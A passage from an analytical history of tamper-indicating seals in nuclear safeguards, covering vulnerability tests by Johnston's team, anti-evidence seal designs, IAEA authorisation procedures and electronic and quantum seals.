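- Type 3 fools an inspector who opens the seal and examines it carefully inside and out.
- Type 4 fools state-of-the-art forensic analysis.

By 2002 the team had classified about 15 percent of its 289 defeats, or roughly 43, as type 4, meaning that it could not identify any method or technology that would detect them. It had not tested all of these with every forensic technique, and it acknowledged that nobody could prove that no detection method existed.

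This scale is more informative for nuclear safeguards than the 43-second median because a host state has plenty of time to attack a seal. An attack on a metal cup seal must survive something like a type 3 inspection to get past the IAEA's normal procedure, whereas the normal procedure for a cheap commercial seal may be a glance and a check of the serial number. Getting past the first procedure is a much greater achievement than getting past the second, but each defeat adds one to the total.

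The tests may have understated the danger in other respects. Johnston and Garcia pointed out that a team with a limited budget cannot try every attack and never knows whether it has found the best one. The team concentrated on simple, rapid methods and went no further because those were enough. A state could spend far more time and money, and could use the high technology that the testers never needed. The results therefore show that an attacker with modest means could defeat these seals under the procedures assumed, but they do not establish the limit of what a state could do.

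### Seals in nuclear use

The team repeatedly said that its findings applied to nuclear seals. In *Nuclear safeguards and security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005) reported studying at least 20 seals then in use for nuclear applications somewhere in the world, along with others under consideration, and defeating all of them quickly with low-tech methods. They added that high-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than many cheap mechanical ones. Across the later sample of 393 attacks, however, the more technologically advanced seals took slightly longer to defeat on average, with a correlation of 0.19.

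In 2006 Johnston gave a larger number, writing that 46 of the 244 designs were in use "somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards". This is the 19 percent that Argonne later quoted. The team had defeated all 244 designs, including these 46, and Johnston wrote that none of the 46 had required a sophisticated attack.

Johnston's phrase covers much more than the IAEA, so 46 is not a count of defeated IAEA seals. The same article mentions wax seals in "the Russian nuclear-safeguards program", meaning Russia's own protection of its material. Such national programmes use many seals that the agency does not. The 2005 figure is broader still, since "nuclear applications" can include transport and waste.

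The team did not publish results by agency, so the statistics do not show how many of the IAEA's seals were among the 46, how long those seals took to defeat, or whether the attacks would have got past the examination in Vienna. According to the 1997 press release, the IAEA had asked the researchers to consult for it, and the 2010 talk lists both the IAEA and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, among the team's sponsors. It would be surprising if the team had tested none of the IAEA's seals, but the public record does not support the claim that they were defeated in 43 seconds.

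All 46 designs in nuclear use were defeated, so a seal's selection for safeguards was poor evidence that it was secure. Johnston (2001) stated the general finding more cautiously than the later papers did, writing in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* that most current seals appeared highly vulnerable to simple, rapid attacks, but that better seals or better ways of using them could change that.

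### Contact memory buttons and radio tags

The team also tested two kinds of electronic tag. A contact memory button is a chip in a rugged metal case that transmits its data when a reader touches it. A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag communicates with its reader by radio. Most tags of both kinds have no battery and draw power from the reader. Companies use them to track items such as beer kegs and luggage.

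Buttons were also used in inventory systems at nuclear stores. Johnston and colleagues warned in 2005 that people had begun to describe one such system as if it provided surveillance and could raise an alarm. An inventory system is designed to catch honest mistakes, such as a drum on the wrong shelf, not deliberate deception.

Both kinds of tag were easy to counterfeit and to move to another object undetected. The team could also spoof the tag readers without touching a tag. In *Limitations & Vulnerabilities of RFID and Contact Memory Devices*, Warner and Johnston (2006) report that their first attempt to counterfeit a button succeeded in two hours, the first of which they spent reading about how it worked. They started with no knowledge of the device, but they had experience in physics and in attacking security equipment. The counterfeit cost less than the original and, they say, worked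 better. For RFID tags, they needed two weeks and less than $20 worth of parts to demonstrate five different defeats.

Warner and Johnston relied mainly on other people's work for tags that use cryptography to prove they are genuine. In early 2005, other researchers had defeated a radio transponder used in car immobilisers and payment systems. Its secret cipher had a key only 40 bits long. Warner and Johnston estimated that this left about 130 million transponders open to copying or impersonation. Each was supposed to be distinguishable from the rest, but all had the same weakness because they shared one design. Warner and Johnston also observed that cryptographic buttons lacked effective means of detecting physical tampering.

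Sturdiness was another drawback of using such a device as the identifier in a seal. Tampering with a seal usually has to visibly damage its identifier or change it in some other way, but manufacturers build buttons and radio tags to survive rough treatment. Sandia had met the same problem with its tough mylar labels.

### What was published, and who checked it

The team published its totals, averages and correlations but generally withheld the details of the defeats. In the 1997 release, it said it would not single out commercial products or freely distribute information on how to defeat the seals. Manufacturers and others with a legitimate interest could contact the team to discuss particular weaknesses.

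This was a reasonable policy for devices in use at the time, but it limits what others can conclude. The plots of price against defeat time show hundreds of unlabelled points, so readers cannot tell which designs lasted half an hour and which lasted seconds, or redo the calculations for nuclear seals alone. Johnston and Garcia themselves thought that every assessment should come with a public summary detailed enough for others to judge how thorough it was. Their list of essentials for a full report included the time needed to practise each attack, the off-site preparation and any inside information the attackers used. The published totals for the 244 designs include none of these.

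They also wanted assessors to declare any conflict of interest, having in mind manufacturers who test their own products and find little wrong with them. The Los Alamos team had the opposite interest, in finding faults with existing seals, because it was developing its own. These included "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret and erase it when opened. The Vulnerability Assessment Team's *More Information about the VAT* (2013) lists new seal designs and a dozen American patents among the team's achievements. The papers were open about the new designs, often presenting them a page or two after the defeats. The team's interest is a reason to want independent confirmation of its results, but not to think that it invented them, especially since users accepted many of the attacks as workable.

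Jamie Schwettmann and Eric Michaud provided some confirmation in January 2011, when they demonstrated defeats of common commercial seals at Black Hat, a computer security conference. In a comment below Schneier's *Hacking Tamper-Evident Devices* (2011), Michaud explained that they had covered only the most obvious categories because there were thousands of devices, counting variations. The demonstration showed that people outside the national laboratories could also defeat seals. But it did not repeat the measurements on the 244 designs, and it was not fully independent, because Michaud had previously worked with the Argonne team.

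In *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti tamper devices*, Michaud told Thibodeau that seals of the same type were also used on containers that might hold nuclear material or equipment, which he called "a massive risk". He had asked one manufacturer for a sample and received a stack of genuine, usable seals. This supports Johnston and Garcia's assumption that an adversary can get plenty of seals to practise on, at least when the seals are sold commercially. The IAEA's metal cup seal is harder to counterfeit because a blank from the factory lacks the scratched solder.

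## 1997 to 2010: why seals failed, and proposed remedies

### Evidence within the intruder's reach

Johnston's team attributed its success in defeating so many seals to a flaw that nearly all of them shared. A conventional seal must preserve the evidence that it was opened until an inspector checks it, which Johnston and Warner (2006), in *Anti-Evidence Seals*, call a "fundamental design flaw". In a mechanical seal the evidence is damage, such as a cut wire or torn film, and in an electronic seal it is an entry in memory or a warning on a display. An intruder can reach the evidence in either kind of seal, and in nuclear safeguards may have months to repair the damage, erase the entry, or replace the seal with a new one. In the team's experience, few other attacks were as easy or as likely to go unnoticed.

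The flaw does not explain every defeat, since an intruder who bypasses the seal has no evidence to hide in it. It also applies only partly to the metal cup seal, because a replacement would lack the original's recorded scratches. A host state would have to forge those scratches, or open and close the original without leaving traces that the technicians would recognise.

A burglar alarm reports an intrusion at once, so it doesn't have to store evidence, but the intruder can try to block the signal. The usual remedy is for headquarters to query the alarm at intervals, as RECOVER would have done, and for the alarm to send authenticated replies. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring*, described several difficulties with this in treaty work. An intruder might finish between two queries. A host state might refuse to let foreigners send signals into its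 plant, or to let out encrypted data that it could not read. Encryption also gives little protection if the adversary can get at the instrument and read the key.

### Ordinary security in reverse

The team also thought that people who chose equipment for international inspectors often had the wrong adversary in mind. In ordinary security, owners protect their own goods in their own buildings against outsiders and dishonest employees. Johnston and Morten Bremer Maerli, a researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, point out in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (2003) that treaty monitoring reverses almost all of this. The adversary is the host state, which owns both the nuclear material and the building where the visiting inspectors mount their cameras.

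Guards and fences help an owner keep thieves out, but they do not help inspectors when the party under inspection controls them. Johnston and Maerli cite a suggestion that the security fences at Russian nuclear sites could assist treaty monitoring, although Russia owned the fences and would be the party under inspection.

They estimate that a state can call on a million to a billion times more people and money than an individual or a small group. This is a rough estimate, but a state can certainly hire specialists in covert entry, electronics and codebreaking. It can also rely on its staff's loyalty, because employees who help it cheat are following orders rather than betraying their employer, as they would be if they helped a thief. Thieves risk prison or being shot, but officials who cheat for their government risk very little, and the state itself may escape sanctions by bargaining and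 stalling.

Inspectors also can't rely on secrecy. A plant owner can hide how its alarms work, but a host state can insist on understanding and approving any equipment inspectors bring in, because it has legitimate worries about safety and espionage. A safeguards seal therefore has to work against an adversary who knows its design.

The same worries may prevent foreigners from touching sensitive containers, in which case the host state's staff attach the seals while inspectors watch. Johnston and colleagues warned in 2005 that few seals, if any, were designed for an installer with a hidden agenda. Such an installer might leave the seal not quite closed, or switch it for another by sleight of hand.

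Johnston and Maerli's main complaint was that the IAEA had adopted two American domestic designs, the metal cup seal and the T-1, with only minor changes. The American laboratories maintained that the agency used such seals only after modification. Johnston and Maerli relied on examinations by Johnston's own team and did not describe the changes, so readers cannot judge the dispute. Even if the changes were small, that would not prove a seal unsuitable, given the IAEA's stricter examination. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how people chose safeguards equipment. If nobody had reconsidered the seal with a state as the adversary, its suitability would have been partly luck.

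### The Time Trap

Johnston proposed an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret from the start and erases it when opened, whereas a conventional seal acquires evidence when opened. An inspector who finds the secret missing or wrong concludes that someone has been inside. An intruder cannot hide the entry by repairing damage, and a perfect copy of the hardware is useless without the secret.

The team built a prototype called the Time Trap from about eight dollars' worth of parts. It has a microprocessor, a clock, a light sensor and a small display, and it goes inside the container. It works as follows:

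1. The inspector switches it on. It picks a random secret number, K, between 1 and 65,535 and displays it. The inspector writes K down, puts the device in the container and closes the lid.
2. Every minute, the device computes a two-letter code from K and the time. It uses a hash function, a formula that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can easily work backwards from the result. The display stays blank.
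3. When the container opens and light reaches the sensor, the device erases K within a few microseconds. It then permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute.
4. An inspector opening the container compares the displayed time with a clock, and uses the written record of K to compute what the code should be. If the time and the code are both right, the device has detected no earlier opening.

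Suppose the host state opens the container on 3 March and the inspector comes on 10 June. The device will show the March time and code. To deceive the inspector, the state needs a display with the June time and code, but it cannot compute the June code because the device has erased K.

Each letter comes from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes, and a blind guess has a 0.6 percent chance of being right. A state that knew the formula could raise its chance to roughly 2 percent. About 390 values of K would fit the code it saw in March, and it could work out which June code each would produce and choose the most common one. A longer code would make this prototype weaker unless K also became longer. With four letters, only a handful of values of K would fit the March code, and the state would have a good chance of guessing the right one. Even with two letters, though, a state that had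 to open five containers would have to guess five codes correctly.

Other designs use a password. In the Talking Truck seal, a device inside a lorry communicates by radio with a reader outside. If the reader sends the right password and nobody has broken in, the inspector hears the slogan, out of 135, that the reader selected at the start of the journey. After an intrusion or a wrong password, the inspector hears a different slogan, and the intruder cannot tell that it is the wrong one. In another variant, the inspector sends the seal a random number and the seal computes a reply with a secret function, which it erases if it is opened. This resembles attestation in computer chips. Johnston considered this variant less secure than a password seal because users might reuse the same secret function.

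Anti-evidence seals also make it harder for inspectors to report checks they never made, which the American navy calls "gundecking". If headquarters keeps the secret, an inspector has to read the seal to report the right code. The IAEA already had a similar protection for its metal cup seals, since inspectors had to bring them back to Vienna.

Johnston and Warner exaggerated slightly in calling this a completely new principle. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco had noted four years earlier that electronic seals often erased their encryption keys when they detected tampering. They argued that those keys were less secure because the seals had been transmitting data that might help a codebreaker, whereas an anti-evidence seal reveals no information until someone opens it.

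### Leaked secrets, dead batteries and missed entries

Anyone who learns K can compute every future code, build a counterfeit and pass the inspection. Johnston and Warner limited the danger by having the seal choose a new K for each use, so each K had to stay secret for only one shipment or storage period. But an IAEA seal may stay in place for up to three years, and the Time Trap displays K during installation, in a building where the host state may have its own cameras. K might also leak from the IAEA. Johnston and colleagues complained in 2005 that the agency did little or no background checking of its inspectors and analysts.

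The metal cup seal is safer in this respect, because a spy who stole the agency's photograph of the solder would still have to reproduce the scratches in metal. A spy who stole K would then need only a working copy of a cheap device. The theft of K might also leave no trace, so the agency would keep trusting a seal that no longer provided any evidence.

Power failures are less dangerous because the Time Trap monitors its battery and treats an abnormal voltage as tampering, so a dying battery should cause a false alarm rather than a missed opening. False alarms are still expensive if inspectors have to measure a container's contents again, and they give a cheat an excuse. Johnston had noted that a host state could blame a forklift accident for damage to a seal on the outside of a container. Putting the seal inside removes that excuse, but the state could blame the battery instead. Designers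 of secure enclosures for AI chips face the same difficulty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests exploring physical unclonable functions, which derive a secret from tiny manufacturing variations in a chip, as a way to avoid tamper responses that depend on a battery.

The most serious failure is an entry that the sensor misses. K survives, and when the inspector later opens the container, the display shows the right time and code. Anti-evidence prevents an intruder from hiding an entry once it is detected, but it doesn't make detection more likely. The Time Trap could take up to 14 more sensors, which it read in an unpredictable order. In another prototype, a colour sensor monitored an irregular painted pattern, so that any tool passing between them would change the reading. These measures make an undetected entry harder, but a host state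 that knows the design could spend months looking for a way past them.

Clock drift is also a problem in long storage. A host state might open the container shortly before the inspectors do, and an inaccurate clock would not show the difference. For shipments, Johnston proposed guarding the container on arrival for as long as the likely clock error, typically less than a minute. But the clock was accurate only to a few seconds a day, and an error of three seconds a day would add up to 18 minutes in a year and almost an hour in three years. Correcting for temperature would reduce the drift at little cost. Another drawback for storage is that inspectors must open the container to check a Time Trap, whereas they can query a password seal from outside.

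Johnston and Warner rated the Time Trap's security as high and that of conventional seals as low. These were the inventors' own ratings, and the team had shown that such ratings could be unreliable. The team had devised more than 20 new seals but had money to develop only four of them beyond a proof of principle. Johnston and Warner blamed a lack of interest in Washington, where, they said, the Department of Energy had pursued no significant new seal since 1993. The prototypes show that anti-evidence seals can be cheap to build, but not how long one would withstand the kind of attack that the team had used on other seals.

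### The Town Crier

The team applied the same idea to live monitoring in the Town Crier system. The name refers to the medieval crier who called out every hour that all was well, so the townspeople would take silence as a warning. In the system, sensors feed a computer that sends headquarters a short "All OK" signal at regular intervals. Each signal is the next entry in a one-time pad, a list of random values, each used only once. Headquarters has the same list. If the sensors detect an intruder, the computer erases its list and the correct signals stop. At one byte a second, a year of signals requires a list of only 32 megabytes.

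The Town Crier system was meant to solve what Johnston and colleagues called the "Fundamental Dilemma" of treaty monitoring. The host state worries that equipment supplied by inspectors will spy on it, but the inspectors do not trust readings from equipment the host state supplies. A Town Crier system sends out almost no information and receives none, so the host state could build the equipment itself and let the inspectors load the secret list. To discourage the state from rigging it, the inspectors would ask for several identical sets, choose one at random to install, and take others home to dismantle.

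Random choice can be a strong protection. Suppose the state supplies ten sets, and the inspectors choose at random one to install and three to dismantle. If the state rigs one set, there is a 10 percent chance that the inspectors will install it. The state's best strategy is to rig two, which gives it a 13 percent chance that the inspectors will install one without finding the other. But there is also a 53 percent chance that they will find a rigged set among the three they dismantle. This assumes that dismantling a set always reveals the rigging, which would be hard to guarantee against a capable state.

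The team tried an early version at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, and then put a prototype in a salvaged 1989 delivery truck. The prototype used two laptops and sensors made for school science lessons, and guarded an empty plutonium container. In 171 hours of monitoring, one signal out of 616,322 failed to arrive. The truck was parked for all but three of those hours. The system raised no false alarms and detected all 16 intrusions, plus 30 more in shorter trials.

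These results are good evidence that the signals were reliable over short distances, but weak evidence about security. Each intruder acted alone and came in by the rear door or from the driver's compartment, and nobody attempted a subtle attack. The radio reached only 50 metres, so an escort car had to follow the truck. Some other types of sensor worked when the truck was parked, but its worn suspension made them unreliable on the road. Adding sensors to catch a more careful intruder could therefore cause more false alarms.

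A Town Crier system fails in much the same ways as a Time Trap. An intruder with a stolen list can imitate the signals. A power loss or communications fault stops them, and headquarters must treat a communications fault as an intrusion if it lasts long enough for someone to break in. Sending the same signal by several routes would make such faults rarer. If the sensors miss an entry, the reassuring signals continue.

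Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) argued in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption did not protect the data that safeguards instruments record well enough against physical and electronic attacks. They proposed a related cipher that combined a one-time pad with a traditional substitution cipher.

### Rules for using seals

Most of the team's advice concerned how people used existing seals, so following it would cost much less than inventing new ones. In a passage that Weichselbraun quotes, Argonne argued that with good procedures "a modest seal can provide excellent security", while a sophisticated one may be worse than useless if people use it badly and trust it. These procedures cover a seal's whole life, from purchase and storage to disposal.

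Johnston and Warner put training first. They wanted inspectors to learn the weaknesses of the particular seal they used, handle attacked samples, and practise finding the signs. The specialists' poor results in Santa Barbara support this advice. For the metal cup seal, seeing attacked samples matters most for the technicians in Vienna who examine it. Such training carries a risk, because anyone who learns to recognise an attack also learns something about how to carry it out.

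Users also need to control their spare seals. An adversary with a supply of genuine seals can practise on them, use them for parts, or use one to replace a seal it has broken. The IAEA was fairly careful about this. Its laboratory packed new metal cup seals in boxes of ten and sent them in secure suitcases to headquarters, where technicians registered each one before sealing it in plastic for the inspectors.

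For treaty work, Johnston and colleagues recommended two rules, "choose or keep" and "keep the used parts". Under the first, inspectors randomly decide which seals to install and which to take away for examination, as in the Town Crier scheme. Under the second, they take the used seals with them, so that the host state can't study or reuse them and a laboratory may find what an inspector in the field would miss. The IAEA was already handling its used metal cup seals as its critics advised.

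### "Security theater"

By 2010 Johnston and Warner, now at Argonne, were using harsher language. Their paper *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* described the seal programmes of many organisations, nuclear and non-nuclear, as "security theater". Schneier, a security writer, had coined the term for measures that make people feel safer while providing little or no security. Johnston and Warner said the seals were easy to defeat, the procedures were inadequate, and the people who installed and inspected the seals almost always lacked the necessary training.

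They thought security theater could sometimes be useful. It can discourage an adversary who mistakes it for real security, at least for a while, and it can give negotiators something easy to agree on before they attempt stricter measures. It can also get inspectors into a nuclear plant, where they may learn more from informal conversations and from looking around than from the official procedure. It does harm when people mistake it for real security or prefer it to a measure that would work.

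They thought a thorough vulnerability assessment was the best way to tell the difference. Because assessments were slow, expensive and often unwelcome, they also listed 25 warning signs, including great confidence in a device, promoters with a conflict of interest, hostility towards critics, and the lack of a clearly defined adversary. They judged that 16 of the 25 often applied to nuclear seal programmes. They found 17 for information barriers, which measure a secret object such as a warhead and show inspectors only an unclassified result, and only six for the two-person rule used at nuclear sites.

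The scores are less objective than they look, because Johnston and Warner wrote the list, chose the examples, did the scoring and counted every sign equally. They acknowledged that others might score differently and that some signs also apply to effective measures. Several signs apply to their own work on anti-evidence seals, which were a favourite technology of their inventors, who were proud of them and had an interest in their success. The list is useful for finding questions to ask about a seal programme, but only an assessment of the IAEA's seals under the agency's own procedures could show that its programme was theatre.

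Their criticism of information barriers is more persuasive because it does not depend on the score. Inspectors would have to trust a reading from a device that the inspected state would probably build, control and operate. Johnston and Warner suspected this problem might have no solution, and thought researchers had spent most of their effort on easier ones, such as making the device reliable and keeping it from revealing secrets.

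### The case for an imperfect seal

The IAEA appears not to have published a formal reply to these criticisms. It certainly knew of them, because Johnston and Garcia presented a paper on low-cost ways to improve seals at its safeguards symposium in Vienna in October 1997. The nearest thing to an answer is the technicians' belief that the metal cup seal, which had been in use for more than forty years, was robust because nobody had defeated it. This reasoning is circular. It is also hard to reconcile with a rule of thumb that Weichselbraun reports from the profession, that a seal design should be used for only a limited number of years because the longer it circulates, the more likely someone is to defeat it.

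Safeguards practitioners argue more convincingly that no seal has to protect nuclear material alone. A booklet from the US Department of Energy (2021) lists seals alongside inspections, accountancy, measurements, surveillance, environmental sampling and checks on a plant's design. The IAEA wrote in its Bulletin in 2016 that it typically used COBRA seals together with metal ones for greater reliability, and that seals were "very efficient in deterring unauthorized access". Los Alamos National Laboratory had conceded in 1997 that a defeated seal did not necessarily mean a failed security programme.

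On this view, a good seal is one that a state would not dare to attack, and that depends on more than whether a skilled person can defeat it in a laboratory. The state can practise on copies, but it cannot rehearse the examination in Vienna or be sure what the technicians will notice. Suppose it thinks each forged seal has a 90 percent chance of passing. If it has to open five containers and the chances are independent, the chance that all five forgeries pass is only 59 percent. The 41 percent risk of exposure might deter the state, even though any one forgery would probably pass. A forged seal is also much harder to explain away than a broken one, which could have been damaged by accident.

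This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from the Los Alamos results that safeguards do not work, but it is a weaker defence of any particular seal. If the state has found a class break, the five chances are not independent, and a state that knows it has one need not fear the seal. Deterrence also requires consequences, and Johnston and Maerli observed that the treaty set no automatic penalties for cheating. Because an accusation would be serious, governments might also demand stronger evidence than a few suspicious marks on a metal seal.

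The other measures may not be independent of the seals either. Inspectors often leave cameras, instruments and calibration standards in the host state's building between visits, and Johnston and Maerli pointed out that seals often protect this equipment too. A state that could defeat those seals might be able to tamper with the equipment the agency would use to check its suspicions.

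## 1998 to 2018: testing before approval, and electronic seals

### How the IAEA authorises a seal

By 2008 the IAEA required a new safeguards device to pass four evaluations before inspectors could use it routinely, according to Richter (2008) in *Containment and Surveillance – Status and Perspectives*. Qualification tests checked that the device could survive in a nuclear plant, including under radiation. In a vulnerability assessment, someone outside the agency looked for ways to defeat its hardware and built-in software, including the way it authenticated and encrypted data. The device also had to pass field tests and acceptance tests, which included a review of how easy it was to use. In 1984 American officials had judged safeguards equipment by a list of qualities that left out how hard it was to defeat.

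Assessors typically begin by listing who will handle the device at each stage of its life. They then look for attacks those people could attempt and propose a remedy for each. Richter wanted them to examine the whole system, not just its cryptography.

According to the IAEA's 2011 equipment manual, an independent body assesses every authorised sealing system "to ensure that weaknesses are mitigated". This would include the metal cup seal, so the agency had a better reason to rely on it than its technicians' belief that nobody had defeated it. But the results are not public, and mitigating a weakness may not eliminate it.

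The assessors are independent of the designers, but they often come from the same small group of government laboratories and national programmes. An Australian team assessed the digital module in the agency's standard surveillance camera under a joint task with Germany. According to Blair, Sandia's work for the agency included assessing an ultrasonic sealing bolt and developing a new electronic seal. People who assess each other's devices may share assumptions about what an adversary would try.

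The market for safeguards equipment is very small, so custom devices are expensive. Member states pay for most of the development to keep that cost out of the price the agency pays. By Richter's estimate, a custom device takes at least four to five years to design, test and approve. A negative vulnerability assessment near the end of that period can waste much of the investment. Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, warn that such a result can cause delay and considerable extra expense, or stop the agency from deploying the seal. By then the designers, the sponsoring state and the agency all have reasons to hope for a positive result.

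### Assessors at the design stage

In 1998 the General Physics Institute in Moscow suggested that a public-sector vulnerability assessment team work with the designers from the start and point out inherent weaknesses while they were still cheap to correct.

In *TID Environmental Performance Testing In Support of the Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility*, Tanner, Undem and colleagues (2002) reported tests of seals for a nuclear weapons material store that the United States was helping to build at Mayak, in Russia. They put 70 units of most types through heat, humidity, radiation and mechanical tests, while Los Alamos separately assessed how easy the seals were to defeat. They recommended the metal cup seal for the containers. They preferred it to an electronic alternative partly because the electronic seal's reader and software might become obsolete during the store's 50-year life.

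The covers over the storage tubes were a bigger problem. Their designers had not left a suitable place to attach a seal, and a mock-up showed that none of the loop seals would work on them. Tanner and colleagues proposed a modified cover that would take standard IAEA seals, but they understood that the change would cost too much and delay construction. They concluded that no internationally accepted seal would work there, which put a greater burden on the rest of the monitoring.

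The VOID-3, an adhesive label developed for the IAEA, followed the Russian suggestion. Adhesive seals clearly needed improvement, since Johnston's team had defeated every adhesive tape it examined. Johnston, the agency's best-known critic, co-wrote the 2010 paper on the VOID-3, which included a better way of developing the agency's seals. Brockman and colleagues report that involving assessors "early and often" avoids many of the problems of testing a finished design, but costs more and delays deployment.

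Early assessment is more likely to be worth the delay when finished designs often fail. If it adds six months to every project and a redesign after a negative result takes two years, it must reduce the chance of a negative result by more than 25 percentage points to save time on average. Even if it adds more time than it saves, it may be worthwhile because it could catch a weakness that the final assessment would miss. Early assessors can become attached to a design they helped to shape, so a different team should carry out the final assessment.

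The agency treated the improved label as a short-term seal. Its 2011 manual describes an adhesive seal, code-named VOID, that deforms detectably if someone removes and reattaches it. Inspectors were to use it for 24 hours or less. This limit denies the host state the months of access it would have to a metal cup seal, and it adds no manufacturing cost.

### VACOSS and EOSS

The agency was also relying more on seals that inspectors could check without removing them. In 2009 inspectors checked 8,532 seals in place, including COBRA, ultrasonic and electronic seals, and detached another 19,662.

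The agency's first electronic seal was VACOSS, the Variable Coding Seal System, which the Jülich research centre in Germany began developing in the 1970s. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) describes a battery-powered microprocessor that monitored the opening and closing of a fibre-optic cable. The battery was meant to last more than a year. The agency adopted VACOSS for routine use in the early 1990s, and inspectors could read the seal's record of openings and closings on site with a palmtop computer.

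The IAEA began to withdraw VACOSS in 2006. The seal's manufacturer no longer supported it, and its technology was out of date. The agency called the replacement, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), more secure, but did not report that anyone had defeated VACOSS. Sandia had assessed EOSS for vulnerabilities in the late 1990s, before inspectors began to use it in 2006.

EOSS sends a pulse of laser light around its fibre loop about eight times a second. If a pulse does not arrive, the seal records that the loop has opened. It also checks for light when its own laser is off, because any light then would mean someone was shining another source into the fibre. The light travels through a glass core nine thousandths of a millimetre wide, so anyone trying to divert it around an opening would have to align the fibres very precisely. According to the 2011 manual, there was no known way to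 splice the fibre between two pulses.

The seal keeps three logs. The first records each opening and closing of the loop, with the date and time. The second records users logging on and off, new sets of keys, and possible attacks such as refused requests from the network. The third records the seal's condition, including battery use and the highest and lowest temperatures. Inspectors can read up to 32 seals through one cable, or the agency can query them remotely.

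Unlike a metal cup seal, the electronic seal needs power, and this was a weak point. The agency had wanted a seal that would run for up to three years on batteries, but according to the manual, the seal's two main cells last two years. Long installations can use external power.

### Secret keys

The logs would be useless as evidence if the host state could edit them or send the agency a false version. EOSS prevents this by authenticating its messages with secret keys. It computes a check code from each message and a key, and the agency verifies the code with its own copy of the key. If someone changes the message, the code no longer matches, and a forger without the key cannot work out the right one. The seal also uses its keys to check that commands come from an authorised user.

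The seal stores its keys in an inner compartment with the other sensitive electronics. The batteries and connectors are in an outer compartment, so that agency staff can service them without disturbing the keys. Switches detect when the electronic housing is opened, and a foil of very fine wires lines it to detect drilling. If either detects an attack, the seal erases the keys and becomes unusable. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years powers the erasure. Some memory chips can retain data in extreme cold even without power, so the seal also erases its keys if its temperature falls too low.

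This design partly addresses Johnston's objection that conventional seals leave the evidence of opening within the intruder's reach. The log is still inside the host state's building, but breaking into the housing to alter the log destroys the keys, much as opening an anti-evidence seal destroys its secret. An intruder would have to enter the container without causing a log entry, or obtain the keys some other way.

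Keys can leak from the agency as well as from the seal. EOSS used Triple DES, a cipher in which the sender and verifier use the same key, so anyone who stole the agency's copy could forge messages. Generating a new set of keys limits the damage, provided the new keys cannot be worked out from the old ones. The seal logs each new set, so inspectors can also look for unauthorised changes.

### The T-1 and the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array

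In the United States, Sandia developed electronic seals that reported by radio. It had learned to authenticate data from unattended instruments while working on seismic stations in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In 1989 it applied that experience to a radio seal. A later model, the T-1, monitored a loop of plastic fibre and could send and receive messages. Blair notes that the IAEA accepted the T-1 specifically for KAMS, an American plutonium store. Sandia followed it with the T-1A, which had a smaller battery, a plastic case and an internal antenna.

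The next system, the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA), had a longer radio range and used cryptography approved by NIST, the American standards institute. Sandia's public accounts do not explain why it replaced the T-1 series. The changes suggest that range, power and outdated cryptography were among the reasons. However, a laboratory would be unlikely to publicise a weakness in a seal still in use.

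In an RMSA network, each seal stores its messages and sends them to a unit called a translator, which forwards them to a computer on site or elsewhere. According to Hymel, the seals were to run for more than five years on a battery and monitor loops up to 50 metres long. They encrypt their messages and sign them with a private key that never has to leave the seal. The agency verifies each signature with a matching public key, which cannot be used to forge one. This removes a weakness of the EOSS seal, which a thief could imitate after copying the agency's keys.

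Hymel lists the sophistication of active seals as an advantage because it makes an attack more complex. The Los Alamos tests give this claim only weak support, since advanced seals did little better than simple ones. However, the tests do not establish how secure EOSS or RMSA is.

### What cryptography leaves exposed

A signature proves that a message came from a device holding the right key and that nobody has altered it since, which is valuable in a plant that the host state controls. Richter points out that once a sensor unit authenticates and stores its own data, the cables and computers beyond it no longer need special protection. The agency can buy them commercially and let contractors repair them, because it can detect any tampering with the data.

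Encryption, by contrast, hides the contents of messages, including information that could help an attacker. The 2011 manual gives the example of a report that a backup battery has failed, from which an adversary might learn when to cut the main power. Neither technique can ensure that a message arrives. If the host state blocks the signal, the agency learns only that it has lost contact.

A signature does not prove that the message is true. If an intruder makes the sensor register a broken loop as unbroken, the seal will produce a false report with a valid signature. The signature's security also depends on the enclosure, because anyone who can extract the keys without triggering the erasure can sign any message.

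Cryptography cannot protect the join between the seal and the container. A seal can correctly indicate that its loop has stayed closed while someone removes a loose hasp or cuts through the container wall and welds it up again. Inspectors therefore still have to examine the container themselves. At Mayak, a loop seal did not fit the storage covers, a problem that better cryptography would not have solved.

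### A quantum seal

In principle, an intruder could measure the light in an ordinary fibre-optic seal, learn its secret pattern and send an identical signal to the detector. In *A tamper-indicating quantum seal* (2015), Williams, Britt and Humble of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee describe a prototype they built that relies on the no-cloning theorem, a law of physics under which nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

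A source in a secure box produces pairs of photons, or particles of light, that are entangled, which means that measurements on them are correlated in a way that separate light signals cannot reproduce. One photon travels around the loop while its partner travels through a reference fibre inside the box. When they return, they meet at a device with two exits, and detectors record each photon's exit and polarisation. The researchers then calculate

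E = P(different exits) − P(same exit),

where both probabilities refer to pairs with opposite polarisations. For the entangled pairs that the seal uses, E would ideally be 1. For photons that are not entangled, it cannot exceed 0.5. An intruder who substitutes a new photon for the one in the loop breaks the entanglement and lowers E.

The prototype reached about 0.8. For a ten-second sample, Williams and colleagues calculated a better than 99.99 percent chance of detecting a false signal and a one-in-a-billion chance of a false alarm, or about one false alarm in 300 years of continuous sampling. The calculation depends heavily on the measurement error, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.04. The claimed performance is achievable at 0.03, but at 0.04, keeping the same false-alarm rate would reduce the chance of detecting the best possible imitation to about 93 percent.

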